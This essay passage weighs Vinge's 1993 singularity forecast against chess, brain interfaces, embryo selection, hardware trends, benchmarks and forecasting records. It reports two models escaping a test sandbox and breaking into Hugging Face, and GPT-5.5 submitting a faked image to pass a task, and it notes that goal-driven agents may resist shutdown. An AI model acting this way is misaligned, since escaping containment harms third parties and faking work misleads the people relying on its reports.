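The change has gone furthest in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose each move and the international federation lets them use any program they like. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship. He used to win by researching more thoroughly than his opponents. In one game, a book recommended a line that programs of the time rated highly because it won a pawn, although the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards found another move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the programs to calculate. Programs based on neural networks have since removed most such weaknesses. He won the title with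 only two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error.

Edwards thought the main remaining hope was very slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. In one game of the final, he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn one square. He believed he could also force the next step, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

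The next final ended in August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that 126 of its 136 games were draws. The other ten counted as wins only because one of the 17 players, a former champion, died during the event, and ten players shared the title. The federation could find only 15 qualified people willing to play in the following final.

So many draws don't prove that the people contributed nothing. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so once the programs play nearly perfectly, even a brilliant partner can't improve their results. Other kinds of work, such as finding better drugs or shorter proofs, may not have such a limit, and a human partner might remain useful there for longer.

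### Human-AI teams outside chess

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. The losses were mostly in decisions, such as diagnosing a disease or spotting a fake review. Tasks where people created something showed a small average gain, but there were too few of these experiments to be sure of it.

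It is hard for a person to improve the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are. Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis in 90% of cases and a doctor in 70%. The doctor sees the AI's answer and overrules it in a fifth of cases. If she chooses those cases no better than chance, the pair will be right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of cases, better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, she has to overrule it mainly when it is wrong. She needs a good sense of its weaknesses to do that, as the two chess amateurs had with their programs in 2005, and it becomes harder as the weaknesses become rarer.

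The AI systems in those experiments are now old. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. People who worked alone with the model produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it, so the model was a fair substitute for a colleague. The experiment didn't compare these ideas with ones the model produced by itself.

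Amplification can also fail without the user noticing. In early 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first study seemed to work about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no change. Many had refused to do some of their tasks without AI, so the real gain was probably larger.

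Whether these results support Vinge depends on what the team is compared with. A person with an AI usually does better than a person without one, so computers do amplify people. But if the AI would do better still by itself, the team is a route to superhuman intelligence only because it contains an AI. The person may still matter for choosing goals. In his 2010 talk, Vinge paraphrased the novelist David Brin's suggestion that computers could supply the processing power while the human part supplied "desire, setting goals and aims".

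### The speed of a brain interface

Vinge wrote that a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose from menus. He thought tapping the optic nerve might provide about a million bits a second.

People with implants are still well below the lower figure. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first user, a man paralysed below the shoulders, could control a cursor at 8 bits a second. This is like picking the right square from a grid of 256 every second, since 2⁸ is 256. A year earlier, researchers in San Francisco had decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. English text carries about one bit per character, because a reader can guess much of what comes next. At six characters a word, counting the space, 78 words a minute is about 8 bits a second before allowing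 for errors.

Better electrodes can record much more than this. In 2025 the company Paradromics played sequences of tones to sheep and identified the tones from activity in the auditory cortex, at a rate of more than 200 bits a second. The sheep only had to hear the tones, whereas a person using an interface has to decide what to send.

That decision seems to be the bottleneck. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people do almost everything at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, which is about ten characters a second at one bit each. An implant can restore this speed to someone who has lost the use of their hands, which is a good reason to build one. It would do little for the typist, because her fingers already keep up with her thoughts.

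The same problem affects information going into the brain. The optic nerve probably carries more than Vinge supposed (one estimate from 2006 is 10 million bits a second), but someone reading 250 words a minute takes in only about 25 bits of text a second. A link that delivered a million bits of text a second would supply it 40,000 times faster than that person could read.

A brain-computer link would be much more powerful if it let the computer take part in a person's thinking, the way the two halves of the brain work together. About 200 million nerve fibres connect those halves, while Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Nobody knows what signals a computer would have to send for a brain to treat them as its own thoughts. Vinge, who foresaw much of this difficulty, wrote that sticking a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it" and suggested placing the grid while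 the brain was forming, so that the brain could grow around it.

In 2025 Jia Liu's laboratory at Harvard reported placing a soft mesh of electrodes on frog embryos at the stage when the future brain is a flat sheet of cells. As the sheet folded up, it drew the mesh inside. The tadpoles developed normally, and the researchers used the mesh to record from their neurons. This is a first step towards giving an animal new mental abilities, as Vinge imagined. Doing that would also require sending useful signals back to the neurons.

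### Choosing among embryos

Vinge's remaining route was to improve the brain biologically. The method closest to practical use is embryo selection. A couple creates several embryos through in vitro fertilisation, and a laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each. It then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up the tiny effects of many thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as height or IQ. The couple can choose to implant the embryo with the highest score.

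Suppose a couple has ten embryos and a genetic score that has a correlation of 0.3 with IQ, so it accounts for 9% of the variation between people. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the part that the score predicts has a standard deviation of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. Siblings differ less than strangers because only half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families. Among the ten embryos, the standard deviation of the predicted part is therefore 4.5 ÷ √2, or 3.2 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the embryo with the highest score gives an expected gain of 1.54 × 3.2 ≈ 4.9 IQ points.

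The true gain would probably be smaller. Part of a score's accuracy comes from differences between families, because parents who pass on certain variants may also provide more books or better schools. That part doesn't help anyone choose between sibling embryos. If it accounted for half of the correlation, the expected gain would fall to 2.4 points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from the scores available in 2019. Many couples also have far fewer than ten healthy embryos, and the one they choose may not develop into a baby.

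The gain is also not guaranteed for any particular child. Even with the full 4.9 points, the chosen child would have a lower IQ than a randomly chosen sibling nearly 40% of the time.

Companies promise more. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was telling clients to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. That would require a correlation of about 0.37 between the polygenic score and IQ, with no drop when siblings are compared. Nucleus and Herasight began selling IQ scores for embryos in 2025. Late that year the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised clinics not to offer polygenic screening, even for disease, which it said was not ready. The evidence for a gain in IQ still consists of predictions from the DNA of adults. The first child whose parents used a polygenic score was born in 2020, so by 2026 no one could have checked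 an embryo's forecast against the adult's abilities.

Better genetic scores would increase the gain from embryo selection only up to a limit. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing among ten embryos with a perfect score would add about 11.5 IQ points. That would make a great difference to one family, but it would hardly ever produce a mind beyond the existing human range. They thought that repeating the selection over many generations might do so, but this would normally take centuries. Laboratories that could grow eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells could complete several generations without any child being born in between, but by 2025 none could reliably grow them from human cells.

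Even one round of embryo selection takes a long time to affect research. A couple who chose an embryo in 2026 would have a child in 2027, who might start doing original science in the early 2050s. By then computers will have had another quarter of a century to improve. In his 2010 talk, Vinge said that although biological life has its virtues, in this context it "doesn't have legs".

Some of the genetic variants linked to more education are also linked to a higher risk of bipolar disorder, so parents who select embryos for one may unknowingly select for the other. The scores work best for people of European descent, because most of the data come from them. Many people also object to the practice on moral grounds. Disability advocates argue that ranking embryos expresses contempt for people who would rank low, and others see a return of eugenics, even if parents rather than governments now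 choose. Defenders reply that parents already try to give their children advantages, for example by paying for tutors. That reply answers the charge of eugenics better than the worry about inequality, since access to tutoring is unequal too.

### A dangerous elite

Vinge also worried that amplification would lead to inequality. He had hoped to find it clearly safer than AI, but a reader of a draft of the 1993 essay warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because evolution has led people to treat competition as deadly, Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

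In his 2005 talk, Vinge credited a fuller version of the argument to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge agreed with the argument but not with the choice of Gannis.

Machines compare less favourably with amplified people than Vinge and Gannis supposed. A mind can be dangerous without inherited aggression, since an agent with almost any ambitious goal has some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Evolution also gave people affection, guilt and a sense of fairness, which engineers would have to build into a machine deliberately. But an amplified person might keep all those feelings and still act on them mainly for the benefit of family or country, as powerful people often have.

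In 2005 Vinge thought governments should encourage public research on amplification, because nobody could ban secret military research on it. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, partly out of fairness and partly because he considered humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". By 2008 he was somewhat more relaxed. He told Orban that it would be unsettling if one segment of society absorbed immense changes and moved away from the rest, but that such people would probably be more benign than most past elites.

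The risk differs by route. Hundreds of millions of people can afford a chatbot, while brain surgery and in vitro fertilisation are expensive and will probably remain so for some time. But embryo selection is so slow that a society would have decades to respond before any elite it produced grew up. Networks can be risky too. Vinge warned that if people used his proposed team software for politics, it would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

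### Whether the route changes what people can foresee

According to Vinge, many enthusiasts found amplification comforting because the singularity "might be as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions" to someone who was steadily becoming smarter. That person might experience small, sensible steps where others saw a sudden break.

This doesn't refute the unpredictability claim, which is about what people can predict in advance. A woman of forty may remember each year of her life as following naturally from the last, but at five she could not have predicted how her life would go.

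The route affects how difficult the forecast is. A change that depends on children growing up gives decades of warning, whereas a program can improve within months. Amplified people would also start with human motives, at least until they learned to alter them, so a forecaster would know more about their goals than about those of a mind built from scratch. Knowing an agent's goals makes it possible to predict where it will end up without predicting its moves.

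Partly amplified people could also act as interpreters, each explaining the minds slightly above them to those slightly below. If each interpreter passes on 90% of what matters, ordinary people will receive about 35% of it after ten steps. That may be enough to know roughly what the most advanced minds are doing, but not to check whether they are right.

This assumes that the human partner keeps getting smarter. If only the computer improves and the person merely agrees with it, as may now be happening in correspondence chess, the person cannot predict what is coming any better than an outsider can. In his 2005 talk, Vinge hoped that amplification would let researchers "keep up as events slide closer and closer to the edge" and give them some control. In chess, people with computers kept up with computers alone for between ten and twenty years.

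## The forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030

Vinge's 1993 essay gives two slightly different forecasts for superhuman intelligence. The abstract predicts that "within thirty years" people will have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", while the body predicts that it will actually be created within that time. Vinge then mentions the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Because a forecast that is always thirty years away can never be proved wrong, Vinge named calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

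### Two deadlines

Vinge's symposium took place on 30 and 31 March 1993, so the thirty years ended in late March 2023. OpenAI had released the language model GPT-4 two weeks earlier. GPT-4 could write a passable essay on almost any subject, but it got long multiplications wrong and did not exceed the best human minds across most intellectual work. Vinge was wrong if he meant that superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

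The claim about means is harder to judge, because people can have the means to make something before they make it. GPT-4 was a transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and most leading models since GPT-4 have been transformers with more computing power and better training. If models of this kind become superhuman by 2030, someone could fairly say that people already had the main ingredients in 2023. But if the last step needs an invention that nobody had made by 2023, people did not yet have the means.

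The other deadline is the end of 2030. Vinge said only that he would be surprised if the event came later, so a late arrival would count against his judgement without strictly refuting him. Suppose he gave a 5% chance to a date before 2005 and a 10% chance to a date after 2030, and spread the other 85% evenly over the 26 years in between. Twenty-two of those years have passed without the event. The remaining four had 13% of the original probability and all later dates had 10%, so someone with no other evidence should now give a 57% chance that the event will come by 2030. This estimate leaves out a good deal of other evidence, most of which concerns what machines have learned to do since 2023.

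### Where the thirty years came from

Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He took his estimate of the hardware a mind needs from *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the same job. He multiplied this by 10,000 to allow for the rest of the brain, which gave ten trillion calculations a second.

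In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range, 2005 to 2030, is almost the same. He therefore allowed very little time for writing the software, although he expected that to be "a tricky process" with many false starts. He also thought that self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. His dates fit that view only if hardware matched the brain near the beginning of Moravec's range.

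Two minority groups at the workshop disagreed with Moravec's estimate. One thought that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. The other cited speculative work on computation inside single neurons, and thought they might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a gap of 1,000 would close in 15 years, by 2007, but a gap of ten billion would take 50 years, until 2042.

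### Present machines and the brain

Thinking Machines built the fastest computer on the first worldwide ranking, published in June 1993. It performed about 60 billion arithmetic operations a second. With that speed as the starting point, each estimate implies a figure for the brain, and later rankings show when computers passed it.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | When machines reached it |
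|---|---|---|
| Moravec's, from the retina | 10¹³ | 2002 |
| 1,000 times the machines of the early 1990s | 6 × 10¹³ | 2004 |
| Ten billion times those machines | 6 × 10²⁰ | The mid-2020s, in AI data centres |

The last row depends on what counts as one machine. The fastest scientific supercomputer of 2025 did about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is more than 300 times too slow. But 300,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips can do 6 × 10²⁰ simpler, sixteen-bit operations a second, and the largest AI data centres now have at least that much computing power.

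Machines have probably had enough raw power to match a brain for some time, but this is hard to judge because nobody knows which events in a brain do the computing. If only the signals between neurons matter, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections each pass about one signal a second, and 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough. If each signal sets off complicated chemistry that also matters, the figure could be far higher. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the main methods of estimating it in 2020 and found figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible. That factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, or 20 years of progress at the old rate, so this uncertainty alone is nearly as wide as Vinge's whole range.

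A machine as powerful as a brain may also learn less efficiently. *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026) points out that developers train language models on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. On the other hand, a machine that proves theorems may need less computing power than a brain, because it doesn't have to control a body. Vinge could use hardware trends to make a reasonable guess about when it would become possible to try building a superhuman intelligence, but not to estimate how long that would take.

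### The signs to watch for

Vinge also described the signs he expected to see before superhuman intelligence emerged. For a while, critics of machine intelligence would get good press. Then automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity" and lasting technological unemployment finally arrived.

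Automation has reached higher-level jobs. Vinge's examples in 1993 were programs for algebra and technical drawing, which relieved people of drudgery. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

But machines have not taken over work in quite the order Vinge expected. They have begun proving theorems, which was the work of a very small elite, before taking over chores such as unloading the dishwasher. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he still unloads his own dishwasher but doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

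The evidence for lasting unemployment is much weaker. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentions thousands of job cuts that employers in technology, airlines and other industries attributed to AI. American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month, and most find other work. Vinge's prediction requires that laid-off workers stop finding other work, and a count of job cuts doesn't measure that.

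Vinge also thought ideas would spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. Altman described something similar in 2025, when he wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". By then, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every day, less than three years after its release. But ChatGPT is a product, and the idea of the singularity spread much more slowly. Vinge proposed it on a panel in 1982, and it took more than forty years to become ordinary business news.

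Vinge's last sign was that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, whom he imagined protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". That is almost literally how developers now make AI, because training a neural network consists of adjusting billions of numerical parameters. Researchers have already had small surprises of this kind. Around 2021, two OpenAI researchers who were teaching a small model arithmetic accidentally left it training for days instead of hours, and found that it had gone from memorising sums to solving new ones.

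In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more alarming surprise. During a cybersecurity test, two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, because it might have data that would help them finish the test. Vinge's researchers were surprised because all their earlier models had been "catatonic", whereas OpenAI's earlier models were already very capable, and the company was testing these two to find out what they could do. People were surprised by what the models did with their ability, and nobody thought that a mind had suddenly woken up.

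Most of these signs would also appear if AI became extremely useful but stopped improving short of the best human minds, so they fit Vinge's forecast without strongly favouring it over that alternative. A sudden awakening would have been much better evidence, but it is the only sign that has clearly not appeared.

### What failure would have looked like

In 1993 Vinge thought that if hardware performance levelled off in the early 2000s and no machine ever became superhumanly intelligent, the result would look like a golden age but also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted such an age in 1969, and had said that the development of greater-than-human intelligence would upset his prediction.

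*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) gives a fuller account, which begins with software failures. As programmers try to exploit ever more powerful machines, their projects fail more spectacularly. Vinge notes that human air traffic controllers occasionally run two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. After enough failures, customers stop asking for faster computers because nobody can use them properly, and manufacturers stop making them faster even though physics would still allow it. People are left with superb entertainment, huge databases and an "Age of Failed Dreams". In 2040, the singularity has still not happened, and elderly nerds in retirement homes are asking where it is.

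Vinge still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. The talk is useful because in it he described what we should expect to see if he was wrong, and much of that hasn't happened. The first symptom he listed was that software would still be produced by software engineering. Engineers write the program that trains a neural network, but the network learns its abilities from data. Another symptom was a loss of interest in faster chips, but AI companies have been buying as many as they can get.

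One part of the failure story came true almost on schedule when the speed of a single processor nearly stopped rising around 2005. Manufacturers instead put more processors on each chip, which helped only with work that could be divided into many parts. Neural networks, which learn from data, suited this hardware because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and that work divides very well.

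The failure could still come late. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, asks whether demand for computation will grow as fast as its price falls. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, total spending rises by half, but if they buy only one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter. Quiggin thinks superintelligent agents would push spending up until AI took over the economy. Otherwise, coding and mathematics may be transformed while other fields hardly change, and most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. In late November he found this second outcome a bit more plausible, but added that "no one can tell for sure". As in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, hardware would stop improving for lack of customers, although the software that disappointed them would work very well in a few fields.

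### The Riemann hypothesis

The case that superhuman intelligence has already arrived is strongest in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that the positions of the prime numbers are closely connected to a formula now called the zeta function, and he conjectured where that function equals zero. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, recounts that mathematicians failed to prove this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, for more than 160 years, despite a prize of $1 million. If the hypothesis is true, it limits the error of a simple formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate could be off by at most about 1.1 million (the actual error is 38,263). Similar limits would hold for all larger numbers.

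Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how others could confirm it within a day without understanding it:

- The library of mathematics that the proof uses, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got identical output.
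- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separate checking programs accepted every step, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The proof is correct, but who deserves credit for it is less clear. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. The proof therefore shows what a mathematician and an AI can do together, and is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Vinge would have accepted a superhuman team, since he considered amplification the easier route. The same report contrasts the proof with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are individually less famous, but they are better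 evidence of what a machine can do without a mathematician guiding it.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that, on the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. The 940-page human proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared that day, and according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

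### The Remote Labor Index

A test of paid work gives very different results from the theorems. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how it works. Freelancers on Upwork supplied 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. A typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects where a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

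The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Some of the early gain came from better software around the models. In July, one agent did the work while another acted as the client, opening the files and returning them with complaints until it accepted them or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but even if it had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the next model.

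The human judges are important because the AI judges that the organisers tried instead overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model and looking at its shape.

A score of 41.3% means that the best model fails on most of the projects but does acceptable professional work on about 99 of them across 23 fields, which hardly any person could do. If the projects were evenly spread, a freelancer who succeeded on every project in two fields and failed all the others would score about 9%. The model is therefore broader than any single professional, though usually not as good as a specialist in the relevant field. Even a perfect score would show only that it matched the professionals, because the index gives no extra credit for doing better.

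### Superhuman at what?

If superhuman intelligence only had to exceed the best people in one field, Deep Blue would have qualified in 1997, eight years before Vinge's range began, but nobody, including Vinge, counted a chess program as the singularity. If it has to exceed them in several important fields, and mathematics is one of those, there is a good argument that it arrived in 2026, well within the range. In the sense used here, superhuman intelligence has to exceed the best human minds across most intellectual work, and it hasn't arrived.

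Mollick (2026), who studies AI at a business school, applied an easier standard to the same model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. His answer was "almost", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. By this assessment, the model didn't yet clearly exceed the best experts.

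Tests on everyday office work support the same conclusion. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. This figure overstates how useful the work was, because a report that misses a third of its requirements is less than two-thirds as useful as a finished one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these two models, released soon afterwards, also fell short of the standard for an employee.

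In his 2007 talk, Vinge set an even higher standard: creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that proved every open conjecture but designed mediocre posters would not meet it. In December 2026, four years of his forecast remained. The rise in the score from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months makes the broader standard look reachable in that time, but the remaining projects may be the hardest ones. Nobody has shown that the methods that worked in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, will work as well for design.

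### Who says we are in the singularity?

On 25 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Sam Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity". He called it the moment that he and others "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". ABC News defined the term as the point where AI can improve itself.

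That explanation fits what Altman had written a year earlier, when he announced that the world was past the event horizon. He argued that scientists were already using AI to do faster AI research, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". But he also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which makes it a period that people can be in the middle of. Vinge meant nearly the opposite. His singularity begins when a particular kind of mind arrives, and the smooth curve can no longer be used to predict what follows.

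Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, replied to Altman six days later that we are not in the singularity. They cited Vinge's 1993 essay for the term's "precise meaning", that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, and argued that current AI does neither. Once developers have trained a language model, its parameters are fixed, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. People have to start another training run to make a better one.

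Vinge treated self-improvement as a consequence of the singularity, not as part of its definition. Even a biologically improved person could satisfy that definition. Runaway improvement also would not require a model to edit itself while running. A machine with fixed parameters would fit Good's version if it planned and ran the training of a better successor.

Riemer and Peter's other argument does bear on Vinge's definition. They argue that human and machine intelligence don't lie on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask which is greater. This is a fair description of the present, when AI is far better than people at some tasks and very poor at others. It wouldn't apply to a machine that was better at everything, because such a machine would be ahead however anyone weighted the tasks. Vinge's 2007 wording refers to "every" dimension, so it doesn't depend on a single scale.

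Aaronson sided with Altman in September, in the passage that Tabarrok quoted. He thought the singularity had started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". He imagined sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years, and thought it would plainly have looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. This test is a good way to stop people from raising their standards every time a machine meets them. But it tests only for the beginning of the process, and in 1993 Vinge also described a period of sliding towards the edge before the event itself.

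The most direct denial of Vinge's forecast is the subtitle of Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*: "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Most of the post is his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he argues against Kurzweil's much larger claim that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology will almost instantly change what it means to be human. Quiggin observed that computing had advanced quickly while most of life had not. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. That is a good objection to Kurzweil, but slow change elsewhere is compatible with superhuman AI. The joke about fusion is that it has been twenty years away for as long as anyone can remember, and Platt said the same about AI in 1993. Taken literally, the subtitle puts superhuman AI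 in 2046 and makes Vinge wrong by sixteen years, but a review written in 2005 can't explain why it should take another twenty years from 2026 rather than four.

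## Whether forecasts have failed as AI has advanced

If prediction gets harder as superhuman intelligence approaches, forecasts over a fixed span should already be getting worse. One-year forecasts made in 2025 should have missed more often, or by more, than those made in 2015. Testing this properly would require a long series of forecasts with the same span and scoring, on questions fixed at the start. People who write new questions every year tend to choose ones that seem uncertain at the time, so accuracy depends partly on their choices.

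For AI, the nearest thing to such a series comes from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, which ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report has graded 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. A record of this size could reveal a sudden collapse in accuracy after the fact, but not a gradual decline. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true rate from 50% to 40% would require nearly 400 predictions from before the fall and as many from after it, which would take almost 80 years at ten a year. Detecting a fall from 80% to 30% would require only about a dozen on each side.

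AI predictions also tend to fail together. When reasoning models arrived in late 2024, they proved forecasts about mathematics, programming and science wrong at the same time, so twenty failed forecasts might reflect a single unexpected development. Forecasters also can't keep using the same tests for long. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, found that models now master within months evaluations that were meant to challenge them for years.

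The few one-year forecasts that can be compared don't show accuracy declining as AI has advanced. In 2021, forecasters working for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to score about 13% a year later on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. The best model scored 50%. Respondents to another survey expected a top score of 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and the top score was 81%. The second forecast was too high instead of too low, and its error was much smaller, but it was also easier to make because models already scored about 72% in early 2025 and couldn't exceed 100%.

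### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people made forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 to resolve. Four of those 38 were about what AI would be able to do, and the table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of each.

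| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters thought the Olympiad result was slightly less likely than flipping five heads in a row. But in all four errors, AI improved faster than expected. Forecasters can correct a consistent bias once they notice it, unlike errors scattered at random. The experts also did better than the superforecasters on every question, so knowing about AI still helped.

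The same superforecasters and experts also made large errors about climate technology, where nobody suspects that superhuman intelligence is a factor. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Errors this large are evidently normal in technology forecasting, so the errors about AI are weak evidence of anything special about AI.

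Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Although the forecasters did poorly, the result is encouraging, because a future that people can predict by extending current trends isn't opaque.

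### Dates that moved

Surveys about the arrival of human-level or superhuman AI are harder to score because the predicted dates haven't arrived. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, with ChatGPT released between the two. The wording also made a large difference, since the 2023 date moved to 2116 when Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task.

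Changes in a forecast date are informative even before the outcome is known. Someone who expects to give an earlier date next year should give an earlier date now, so a good forecaster's dates should move later about as often as they move earlier. A date that keeps moving in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is adjusting too slowly to new evidence.

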